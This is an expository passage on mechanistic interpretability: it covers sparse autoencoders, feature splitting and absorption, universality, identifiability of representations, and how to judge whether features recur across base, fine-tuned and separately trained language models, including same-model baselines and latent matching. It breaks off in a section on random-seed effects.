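# Whether features recur across fine-tuned and related language models: family-level correspondence and exact identity

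## Features, dictionaries and related models

Feature correspondence is the question of whether a feature found in one language model also exists in another. A feature here is a property of the input, or of the model's own behaviour, that the model represents internally, such as that a word begins with S, that a passage is in Korean, or that a request calls for a refusal. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, look for features because they hope to read, predict and change what a model does. Most of that work examines one model at a time, but developers release models in groups. These groups include a base model, which learns from general text; its fine-tunes, which are trained further to become chat assistants or specialists; and successors, which are trained anew from random weights.

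The claim that two models "share features" can mean exact identity or family-level correspondence. Under exact identity, a particular feature in the first model has a single counterpart in the second, with the same direction, pattern of activity and effect on the output. Under family-level correspondence, a group of related features, such as those for emotions, matches a group in the second model, but the individual features don't have to match one to one. Family-level correspondence is the weaker claim, so evidence for it does not establish exact identity.

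### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token at each layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, information passes between layers through a running total called the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a shared channel. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Both blocks take the stream as input and add their output to it, so the stream after the second layer is the token's initial vector plus the outputs of the blocks in layers one and two.

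Many neurons, the single units in an MLP's hidden layer, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This is a problem because neurons are the obvious thing to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, in a small language model that the AI company Anthropic trained for the study.

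The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, is superposition: the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so each feature has its own direction, a particular mix of many neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. This is still a hypothesis and may not be the full explanation. Bricken and colleagues give an example of a polysemantic neuron without superposition, in which a single on-off neuron helps predict four equally likely tokens, each signalled by its own feature. The model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to only one feature and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so training favours the neuron that responds to two.

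Directions in activation space seem to be a better unit of analysis than neurons. On this view, an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, with only a few weights above zero for any one token. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that fails in some settings, because some representations are nonlinear or spread over several interacting subspaces.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

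A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to find those directions. It takes an activation vector x from one place in the model and computes two things:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The first line is the encoder, where W is a matrix, b is a vector of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one latent, a learned unit of the autoencoder. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector as x̂ by multiplying each column of D by its latent's activation, then adding the results and a constant vector c. A latent's column in D is called its decoder direction, and the whole set of latents is called the dictionary.

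Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the entries of f. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any token. The columns of D usually have length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by making the activations small and the columns long. Newer variants control sparsity differently. A top-k autoencoder keeps only the k largest activations, and a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent.

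Suppose, for example, that the residual stream has only two dimensions. "Starts with S" has the direction (1, 0), "the word *short*" has (0, 1), and "Korean text" has (−0.71, −0.71). Let these directions be both the rows of W and the columns of D, and set b and c to zero. The token "short" starts with S and is the word *short*, so its activation is (1, 1). Multiplying by W gives 1, 1 and −1.41, and ReLU changes the −1.41 to 0. The decoder adds (1, 0) and (0, 1) and recovers (1, 1) exactly. Three latents fit into two dimensions because they are rarely active together.

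Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. A latent is only an estimate of a feature, because the training objective rewards good reconstruction with few active latents, and more than one dictionary can achieve that for the same model.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a property that one latent covers in a small dictionary is divided among several latents in a larger one. For example, separate latents for algebra and geometry might replace a single "mathematics" latent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an instance in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. One dictionary had separate latents for tokens that start with lower-case "l" and tokens that start with upper-case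 "L". To detect such cases, they train a simple classifier on one latent, then on two, and so on. If adding a second latent makes the classifier markedly better at recognising the property, the two latents probably share it.

Splitting lowers the similarity scores that researchers use for matching, even when nothing in the model has changed. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) works out an idealised case in which several narrow latents divide up the inputs of one general latent and all keep its direction. If two latents share the inputs equally, each one's activation has a similarity of 0.71 with the general latent's, where 1 is perfect agreement. With ten equal shares, the similarity is 0.32, which on its own would look like a poor match.

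Absorption is harder to notice, and arises when one feature implies another, as "the word *short*" implies "starts with S". In the example above, the first dictionary needs two active latents for the token "short", at a penalty of 2λ. Suppose a second dictionary has a "short" latent with decoder direction (0.71, 0.71) and a "starts with S" latent that stays at zero on that token. Its "short" latent alone, with an activation of 1.41, reconstructs (1, 1) exactly. The penalty drops to 1.41λ, so this dictionary has a lower training loss. Absorption complicates comparison of the two dictionaries because their "starts with S" latents have identical directions but only the first activates on "short", while their "short" latents have directions with a cosine similarity (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular) of only 0.71.

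Chanin and colleagues first showed the same effect in a controlled setting with four known features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding wherever the latent for the specific feature was active, and the specific latent's direction became a blend of the two features' directions.

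They then found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S did not activate on the token "short", but a second latent specific to that word did. The second latent's direction overlapped only weakly with the direction for "starts with S", but it was about five times as active on that token as the main latent would normally be, so it supplied a similar amount of the missing information. Removing the overlapping part from the second latent largely removed its effect on the model's spelling answer. The model still represented the first letter, but the dictionary included that information in the latent for "short".

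A one-to-one comparison of dictionaries can make two models look different when their dictionaries only represent the same information in different ways. Separate training runs on the same model's activations also yield partly different dictionaries, which makes the comparison harder.

### How two models can be related

The other obstacle is that two models can use different coordinate systems. As Barez and colleagues explain, the residual stream has no special axes, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and preserve the computation. Nothing makes two training runs that start from different random weights arrive at the same rotation. In an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which ties features to particular axes, but the order of the neurons is still arbitrary.

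A fine-tuned model starts with the base model's weights, and therefore its coordinates. Further training can change individual directions, but it doesn't have to rotate all of them at once.

| Pair of models | Starting point | Coordinate system |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints (saved copies) of one training run | The later copy continues from the earlier one | Shared, though directions may move a long way early in training |
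| A base model and its fine-tune | The fine-tune starts from the finished base model | Shared at the outset; drift depends on the further training |
| Two fine-tunes of one base model | Both start from the same weights | Shared through the base model; each may drift in its own way |
| Separately trained models of one architecture | Different random weights | Not shared, even though the vectors have the same length |
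| Separately trained models of different architectures | Different random weights and usually different sizes | Not shared; the vectors and layers often do not even correspond in number |

For the first three kinds of pair, a researcher can at least try a direction from one model directly in the other, but for the last two this is meaningless and often impossible. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares, among other pairs, Gemma-2-2B (26 layers, 2,304 dimensions) and Gemma-2-9B (42 layers, 3,584 dimensions). Lan and colleagues separate two problems. Each dictionary has its latents in a different order, so researchers have to pair them, for instance by checking which ones are active on the same tokens. The spaces are also rotated relative to each other, so the comparison has to ignore rotation or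 undo it with an alignment map, a fitted function that carries vectors from one space to the other. A crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several models at once, gives the models a common set of latents, so they don't need to be paired.

### The universality hypothesis

The idea that separately trained networks learn the same features predates language-model interpretability. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights, and all four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. Li and colleagues then correlated the activity of units in one network with that of units in another. In the first layer, some units had counterparts with correlations near 1, but the worst-matched units had no correlation above about 0.3.

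They also found that groups of units in different networks spanned similar low-dimensional subspaces even though the individual units did not match. They suggested this could happen if one network covered the subspace of human faces with six units and another with five, because a one-to-one pairing would leave the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner. This finding, made some years before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model, is an example of family-level correspondence without exact identity.

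In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that analogous features and circuits (groups of features joined by weights) form across models and tasks. They called this claim deliberately speculative. Their best-known example was the curve detector, which they reported finding in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. Curve detectors come in families, with each member responding to a different orientation.

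Later work split the claim into a strong and a weak form. Under strong universality, models converge on the same internal representations, while under weak universality they share general principles or algorithms but may implement them with different features and circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) tested both forms on small networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups. Every network used a version of the same algorithm, but networks of identical architecture could build it from different sets of representations, or learn the same ones in a different order. This supports only the weak form, and a result from tasks simple enough to reverse-engineer does not settle what happens in large language models.

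For larger networks the evidence is mixed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects findings that representations are similar across random initializations, widths and architectures, and even between vision and language models, and that the similarity grows with model size and performance. Some researchers take this as a sign of convergence on one "Platonic" representation. Barez and colleagues regard the weak form as supported by recurring features and circuits, but note that the case for the strong form rests mostly on similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile.

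Lan and colleagues proposed that even if autoencoders on different models learn different features, those features may be arranged similarly in space, apart from a rotation. They reported that the arrangements were highly similar between middle layers of several language models. Their method first pairs latents and drops those without a plausible match, so the result applies only to the latents that could be paired.

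Papers also use terms such as "weak universality" differently, so readers have to check what each paper matched with what. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines weak universality to allow specific features to vary between models, whereas *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses it for models of different sizes that do share features.

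### Reusing labels, probes and audits

Interpreting a model takes a lot of work, and much of it would have to be repeated for every new release if nothing carried over. Researchers train a dictionary and work out what thousands of latents respond to. They may also build probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from the activations, or audit the model for signs of bias or deception. If features recur, a team could reuse some of this work on the next model. Barez and colleagues warn that if only general principles recur, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to others.

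Chen and colleagues fitted an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) between two separately trained models of one family, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, and used it to transfer a dictionary from the smaller model to the larger. The transferred dictionary was worse than one trained on the larger model from scratch, but further training brought it to about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch. A probe trained on the smaller model also worked on the larger model's activations, after they were mapped into the smaller model's space, about as well as a probe trained on the larger model.

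How closely features must match across models depends on the use. A dictionary used as a starting point can be wrong in many places, because further training will correct it. An audit that relies on one latent to flag deceptive behaviour works only if that latent responds to the same cases in the new model and has the same connection to behaviour. The latent must also have been reliable in the original model, because if absorption left gaps in what it detects, copying it to another model can copy the gaps too.

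## Stating what would count as the same feature

A latent in one model can resemble a latent in another by having the same direction, responding to the same text, or having the same effect on the output. Two latents can match in one of these ways but not the others, so a claim that two models share a feature is hard to check unless it specifies which kinds of resemblance it covers. Suvorikova and colleagues give a formula for each kind, but the formulas compare two dictionaries for the same location in the same model. This is the simplest case because both dictionaries use the same coordinates.

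### Direction, activation and effect

Let x now stand for an input, such as a token in its context, and a(x) for the model's activation vector on that input. Latent 1 comes from one dictionary and latent 2 from the other. Their decoder directions, d₁ and d₂, have length one, and their activations on each input are h₁ and h₂. E[ ] means an average over inputs.

decoder similarity = d₁ · d₂

activation similarity = E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] × E[h₂²])

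Decoder similarity is the cosine between the two latents' decoder directions. Activation similarity is the cosine between two lists of activations, with one entry per input. It is 1 if one latent's activation is always the same multiple of the other's, and 0 if the two are never active together. The formula does not subtract the average activations, so latents that are often active score higher by chance. Two unrelated latents that are each active at strength 1 for half of all tokens have a similarity of 0.5. If each is active for 1% of tokens, the similarity is 0.01.

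Researchers measure a latent's effect by removing its contribution from the activation vector (ablating it) and recording how the output changes. Let F be the rest of the model, which maps a(x) to the logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities.

e₁ = F(a − h₁d₁) − F(a)

causal similarity = E[e₁ · e₂] / √(E[‖e₁‖²] × E[‖e₂‖²])

Here e₁ is the change in the logits when latent 1 is ablated, and e₂ is the same for latent 2. Causal similarity is 1 if the two ablations always change the logits in the same proportions, and −1 if they change them in exactly opposite directions.

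When the latents come from two models, activation similarity is the easiest measure to apply, because it only requires running both models on the same text and aligning their tokens. Causal similarity requires comparable outputs, such as logits over a shared vocabulary. Decoder similarity requires shared coordinates or an alignment map.

### How the measures come apart

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity don't constrain each other, even when the dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. For example, suppose every activation vector points along one direction p and varies only in its strength s. A dictionary could represent this with two latents that both have direction p, one active when s is at most 2 and the other when s is above 2. Exactly one latent is active on any input, and it reproduces the vector perfectly. The two latents have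 a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0.

For the reverse case, suppose that every activation vector is s(p + q), where p and q are perpendicular. One latent has direction p, the other has direction q, and both have activation s. The reconstruction is again exact, but now the decoder similarity is 0 and the activation similarity is 1. Something similar could happen with real text if two properties always occurred together, for example if all the Korean text in the data were news.

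These constructions show that a high score on one measure is not, by itself, evidence of a high score on the other. They don't show how often trained dictionaries behave this way, because they concern only single pairs of latents. If two dictionaries both contain the pair from the first construction, each latent still has a perfect partner in the other dictionary. The proof also sets the activations directly, including one that rises with s and then drops to zero, which an ordinary ReLU encoder could not compute.

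Causal similarity depends on both of the other quantities, but only in part. For a small ablation, the change in the output is approximately

e₁ ≈ −h₁Jd₁

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each logit per small change in each activation coordinate. If J is the same for every input, Jd₁ and Jd₂ are fixed vectors and only the activations vary. The average E[e₁ · e₂] then splits into E[h₁h₂] times Jd₁ · Jd₂, and dividing by the sizes of the effects gives

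first-order causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(Jd₁, Jd₂)

Causal similarity cannot exceed activation similarity, because the cosine is at most 1 in size. Two latents that are never active together therefore have a causal similarity of zero, even if they point the same way and do the same job on different inputs. This can happen in feature splitting, when narrow latents replace a general one.

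The formula uses the decoder directions only after J has transformed them, and J can completely change the angle between them. Perpendicular directions can have identical effects if the rest of the model responds only to the component along their sum. Suvorikova and colleagues also construct the opposite case, with d₁ proportional to p + εq and d₂ proportional to p − εq. With ε = 0.1, the decoder similarity is 0.98, which most researchers would accept as a match. But if the rest of the model doesn't respond to p, only the small q components have an effect, and they have opposite signs. Whenever both latents are active, ablating one then moves the logits in exactly the opposite direction from ablating the other.

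In a real transformer, J changes with the input because the later layers are nonlinear. A ceiling still applies, but it uses activation similarity with each input weighted by the size of the latents' effects there. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the error of the first-order formula using the curvature of F along the whole path from the original activation to the ablated one, since derivatives at the starting point are not enough to bound it. For example, if F(s) = s + Ks³ and an ablation moves s from 0 to −1, the first-order formula predicts a change of −1, but the actual change is −1 − K. Claiming that two latents have equal effects therefore requires running the ablations, at least on inputs where the latents are strongly active.

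### What equal outputs force

Identifiability theory studies how much a model's outputs determine about its internal representations. It shows how the coordinates of two separately trained models correspond in the extreme case where both models give identical probabilities for every next token after every text.

The theory concerns the last step of a language model. Let z(x) be the final activation vector for text x, with m entries, and let g(y) be the vector that the model stores for each possible next token y. The probability of y is

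P(y | x) = exp(z(x) · g(y)) / Σₜ exp(z(x) · g(t))

where the sum runs over all tokens t. Only differences between token vectors affect the probabilities, so pick any token y₀ as a reference and write g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀). A model meets the diversity condition if its vectors z(x) span all m dimensions and its vectors g₀(y) do too. In other words, the model uses every dimension both to represent texts and to tell tokens apart.

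The linear identifiability theorem, in the form that Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, adapt from earlier work, covers two models with the same m, at least one of which meets the diversity condition. If P(y | x) = P′(y | x) for every x and y, then there is an invertible matrix A such that

z(x) = A z′(x) and g₀(y) = A⁻ᵀ g₀′(y)

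where the primes mark the second model and A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed.

The proof starts by subtracting log P(y₀ | x) from log P(y | x), which cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves z(x) · g₀(y). Since the two models have equal probabilities, z(x) · g₀(y) = z′(x) · g₀′(y) for every text and token. By the diversity condition, there are m tokens whose vectors g₀(y) are linearly independent. If the matrix L has these vectors as its columns, and L′ has the second model's vectors for the same tokens, the m equations become Lᵀz(x) = L′ᵀz′(x). L is invertible, so z(x) = Az′(x), where A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ. A must also be invertible, because otherwise the vectors z(x) could not span m dimensions.

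Features can therefore be the same across models only up to an invertible linear map, which need not preserve angles. Suppose that model B is a copy of model A except that the first coordinate of every z(x) is twice as large and the first coordinate of every token vector is half as large. The dot products between z(x) and the token vectors are unchanged, so the outputs are too. But the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular in model A, become (2, 1) and (2, −1) in model B, with a cosine of 0.6. Whether two features are perpendicular depends on the model's coordinates as well as on the features.

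Probes and steering directions also need different conversions. A steering direction is added to the activations, so it is multiplied by A, like z(x), while the weights of a linear probe are multiplied by A⁻ᵀ, like the token vectors. In the example, this doubles the first coordinate of a steering direction and halves that of a probe.

For any two sets of m linearly independent directions, some invertible matrix A maps one set to the other. Gemma-2-2B has a width of 2,304, so a researcher could pair 2,304 independent directions in it at random with as many in another model of that width and still find an A that matches every pair perfectly. A match is therefore evidence of a shared feature only if A comes from other data, such as the two models' activations on ordinary text.

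The theorem holds for two models of any architecture and depth, but it covers only the last vector before the output. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for earlier layers, where researchers often train dictionaries, as an open problem. The theorem also does not cover a base model and its fine-tune, because fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs. The diversity condition is easy to meet in language models, which usually have far more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2 models, for example, have about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions.

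*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal width. A component of z(x) that is perpendicular to every g₀(y) never affects the probabilities, so a model could store anything there. Once such unused components are removed, two models have equal outputs exactly when the remaining parts have the same dimension and an invertible linear map connects them. A three-dimensional model that uses only a plane can therefore be equivalent to a two-dimensional one. The unused dimension may contain a feature that the smaller model lacks, so two models can behave identically without having the same features.

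In many language models, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, linear properties like this one hold either in all the models that produce a given set of output probabilities or in none of them. These properties are relations among several vectors, so two models can share them even if no vector has the same position in both.

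### Outputs that are close but not equal

Two separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over texts of

Σ P(y | x) log(P(y | x) / P′(y | x))

with the sum over all tokens y. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence can be as small as one likes while no linear map relates the two models' final vectors.

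Nielsen and colleagues start with a model in which each input's vector lies closest to the vector of one label. They construct a second model by shuffling the label vectors and moving the inputs with them, so each input still lies closest to its own label but has different neighbours. Lengthening all the label vectors makes both models more confident without moving the inputs. When they increased the length from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the two models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of vectors, stayed at or below 0.001.

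The KL divergence misses the change because it gives almost no weight to unlikely labels. Suppose one model assigns two labels probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001, and a second model swaps them but otherwise agrees. The KL divergence is only 0.0069, even though the difference between the two labels' logits changes by almost 14. If both labels were ten times less likely, the KL divergence would be ten times smaller, but the logit difference would change by the same amount. Those logits are dot products with z(x), so they carry information about where the vector lies.

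Nielsen and colleagues also compared trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final vectors. In one network, the cluster of truck images lay between automobiles and ships, but in a retrained copy it was between automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, yet the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This shows that networks with similar performance can arrange their classes differently. The result is weaker support for the theorem because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small, and two dimensions leave little room for ten classes.

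Two models' representations are guaranteed to be similar only if the models are also close on the unlikely labels. The 2025 paper proves such a guarantee for a distance based on the variance of differences in log-probabilities, but the bound is informative only when that distance is below 1/(2m). *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler distance. Let u(x) be the list of logits for text x, shifted so that their average is zero.

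(logit distance)² = E[‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²]

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − (logit distance)² / (mμ)

Here μ is the m-th largest variance of the first model's logits along their principal directions, so it measures how much the logits vary along the model's least-used dimension. If they barely vary along it, the two models' logits have to agree very closely for the bound to be informative. The paper has a similar result for concepts. If a linear classifier can read a concept from one model's final vectors, another can read it from the other model's, with an error that shrinks with the square of the logit distance.

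If every label has a probability of at least τ in both models, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. Because τ cannot exceed one divided by the number of labels, this multiplier is at least 23 million for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Even a KL divergence of 0.0001 therefore guarantees at best that the squared distance is below about 2,300.

The 2026 paper tested the difference by distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. It used a set of bird images with 33 classes and 33 annotated attributes, such as crest colour.

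| Network | Class accuracy | Accuracy of linear classifiers for attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student that minimises KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student that minimises absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student that minimises squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The student that minimised KL divergence classified birds as well as the teacher, but its attributes were barely readable above the chance level of 0.03. The logit-trained students kept most of the teacher's attribute information but lost some despite a correlation of 0.99, so a near-perfect score for the whole space does not guarantee that each concept is equally easy to read. However, the logit-trained students also ended with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the student trained to minimise it, so part of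 the gap could come from that student's worse optimisation rather than from what the KL divergence ignores.

Nielsen and colleagues have not tested language models, and they note that other researchers find linear similarity between networks trained in the ordinary way. In the 2025 experiments on synthetic data, wider networks also had more similar representations. Both findings are consistent with the theory. Under the theory, similar outputs alone do not imply shared features, but something else, such as the early course of training, could still make the representations similar, so researchers have to measure internal similarity directly.

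### Four grades of claim

Claims of correspondence differ in how finely they compare the models. The table lists four grades, from the coarsest to the most specific.

| Grade | What must hold | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-space similarity | A permitted map relates the two activation spaces well on average | Any small group of features |
| Family-level correspondence | A chosen feature family has a matching group or subspace in the other model, and matches it better than control groups do | Which member is which, how often each is active, and what each does |
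| One-to-one match | A feature has one clear best partner in the other model by a stated measure | Similarity by the measures not stated |
| Exact identity | The two features agree in direction after a permitted change of coordinates, in activation and in causal effect | Only differences within the same-model baseline |

The first measure, whole-space similarity, compares all dimensions at once, so it reveals little about any one feature. If two models with 2,304 dimensions agree perfectly on all but the ten that hold the family of interest, their mean canonical correlation is still 0.996. The measure can also miss a difference in behaviour. If model B copies model A's final vectors but doubles every token vector, the mean canonical correlation is 1 for both sets of vectors, yet model B gives more extreme probabilities.

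For a family of features, researchers can compare the subspaces it spans in two models instead of single directions. Let the columns of Q_A and Q_B be perpendicular unit vectors that span the family's subspace in models A and B. The singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already chosen in their own subspaces. Two subspaces of equal dimension coincide if all the principal angles are zero.

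A claim of a one-to-one match has to include the measure used, because two latents can match perfectly in direction and not at all in activation. Exact identity requires a match on every measure. No real pair will score exactly 1 on all of them, so the standard is the same-model baseline, the level of agreement between two dictionaries trained separately on one model.

Papers define these terms differently. *ATLAS* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which looks for a Gemma model's feature family in a Phi model and in recordings from mouse brains, also separates structural correspondence from exact identity. But its "exact identity" applies to a local group of directions, and requires a match in the group's geometry and in where the activations lie within it. It treats evidence about causal effects as a further grade, called mediation. A pair of families could therefore count as identical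 under the *ATLAS* definition without meeting the one in the table.

### Redistribution as a finding

Calling a feature "redistributed" requires evidence both that its family recurs in the second model and that the family's members have changed places, frequencies or effects. Showing that exact identity fails is not enough, because it also fails when the second model has nothing like the family, when the alignment map is poor, or when the data are too noisy.

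Seneque and colleagues give testable conditions for saying that a family of features recurs in a second model without being identical. The directions in the second model must preserve the family's geometry, as judged by the angles between the subspaces, and must separate examples that show the relevant behaviour from those that do not. Seneque and colleagues use random, perpendicular and nearby directions as controls to check that the signal is specific to the family. Finally, the activations on the same set of examples must occupy the subspace differently enough to rule out identity, as measured by the shift in the mean and the distances between the two distributions.

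A signal can be present without meeting the conditions. On multiple-choice questions, Seneque and colleagues found a signal near the expected place in the Phi model, but they did not count it as redistribution because it did not separate the examples correctly or beat the controls.

The difference between the models should also be larger than the difference between two dictionaries trained on the same model, because otherwise it could come from the autoencoders alone.

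### A two-dimensional example

Suppose model A is a base model and model B is its fine-tune. Their activations are 100-dimensional and share coordinates, so no alignment map is needed. Each model has a family of two features whose directions lie in the plane of the first two coordinates, with zeros in the other 98. In that plane, model A's directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Model B's are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).

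| | B's first direction | B's second direction |
|---|---|---|
| A's first direction | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| A's second direction | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The best cosine between one of A's directions and one of B's is 0.71, but the two sets span the same plane. The matrix Q_AᵀQ_B has the four cosines in the table as its entries, and both of its singular values are 1, so both principal angles are zero. Each of A's directions is an exact linear combination of B's. The first, for example, is 0.71 times B's first direction minus 0.71 times B's second. This is perfect family-level correspondence without a one-to-one match. The agreement is informative because a random direction in 100 dimensions would have, on average, only 2% of its squared length in that plane.

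The angles alone do not show whether fine-tuning changed anything. If the activations spread equally in all directions within the plane, their spread does not distinguish one pair of perpendicular axes from another, so two dictionaries of the same model could also differ by 45 degrees. The same-model baseline would distinguish a change caused by fine-tuning from an arbitrary choice of axes.

Now suppose that model B has the same axes as model A, so every matched pair has a cosine of 1, and that the models differ only in how they use the plane. Suppose also that each model's activations follow a bell-shaped distribution with uncorrelated coordinates.

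| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Variance along the first direction | 4 | 1 |
| Variance along the second direction | 1 | 4 |

The two variances have swapped and the mean has shifted. The first direction accounts for 80% of the variance in the plane in model A, but only 20% in model B. The squared Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average squared distance A's activations would have to move to reproduce B's distribution, captures both changes. It is 4 for the shift in the mean plus 1 for the change in each standard deviation, or 6 in total, compared with a total variance of 5 in each model. A comparison of decoder directions would show exact agreement and miss both changes. If the family also passed the tests for behaviour and specificity, this would be redistribution.

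The change would matter to anyone who reused a detector. Suppose a team raises an alarm whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2. The alarm would go off on about 16% of inputs in model A, where 2 is one standard deviation above the mean, and on 50% in model B. Raising the threshold to 3 for model B would bring the rate back to 16%, but the alarms might still come from different inputs, because two models can have equal activation distributions and respond to different text. To check, the team would have to run both models on the same inputs and compare their activations on each one.

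## Checking that features can be found twice in one model

A comparison between models should start with a same-model baseline, because two dictionaries of the same model usually differ. To measure this baseline, a researcher trains two dictionaries on one model, matches their latents and records how well the matches agree.

Suppose that 35% of latents match between a base model and its fine-tune. Whether this suggests that fine-tuning changed most of the features depends on how many latents match between two dictionaries of the base model. If only 42% do, the method would find only about 42% even if fine-tuning had changed nothing, and 35% is only seven points lower. If the baseline were 90%, the same 35% would be strong evidence of change.

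The baseline is only fair if its two dictionaries differ in the same ways as the dictionaries in the comparison between models, including whether they share starting weights, which is easy to overlook. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that all the Gemma Scope autoencoders started from the same random seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. An earlier study had matched Gemma Scope latents across adjacent layers, and Paulo and Belrose think its good results probably depended on the shared seed. The same could happen with a base model and its fine-tune. If their dictionaries share a seed but the baseline dictionaries don't, the baseline will be too low and the models will look more alike than they are.

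### Pairing the latents

The simplest way to pair latents is by nearest cosine. For each latent in the first dictionary, a researcher computes the cosine between its decoder direction and every decoder direction in the second dictionary, and keeps the largest. The average of these values is a common score for the whole dictionary. The weakness of this method is that it can pair several latents with the same partner, so two near-copies in one dictionary both count as matched even if the other dictionary has only one latent like them.

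The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by pairing the latents one to one. Of all the possible pairings, it finds the one with the highest total similarity. Suppose that each dictionary has two latents, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

B1 is the nearest match by cosine for both A1 and A2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total cosine of 1.0, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.6. The algorithm maximizes the total, so it pairs A1 with its second-best match.

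When two dictionaries are the same size, the algorithm gives every latent a partner, even if the match is poor, so researchers also need a rule for which pairs to accept. Paulo and Belrose run the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights, which determine when each latent is active. They call a latent "shared" if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. All other latents are "orphans". In their data, most latents' Hungarian partners were also their nearest neighbours, so the choice between the two methods made little difference.

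A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The best of N such cosines is roughly

√(2 ln N / d)

For a dictionary of 16,384 latents in Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, this is about 0.09. It rises only to 0.10 with 131,072 latents.

Real dictionaries probably have a higher chance level, because training does not spread the directions evenly. If all the directions lay within 300 of the 2,304 dimensions, the formula would give 0.25. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found an average cosine of 0.10 between pairs of latents that each respond to a single word in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Random directions would average zero. A best cosine of 0.2 or 0.3 could therefore simply mean that two latents come from the same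 crowded region. A stricter control would use random directions with the same overall spread as the dictionary's.

### What changes with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained top-k autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed. Two such autoencoders shared 42% of their latents. Autoencoders with 131,072 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

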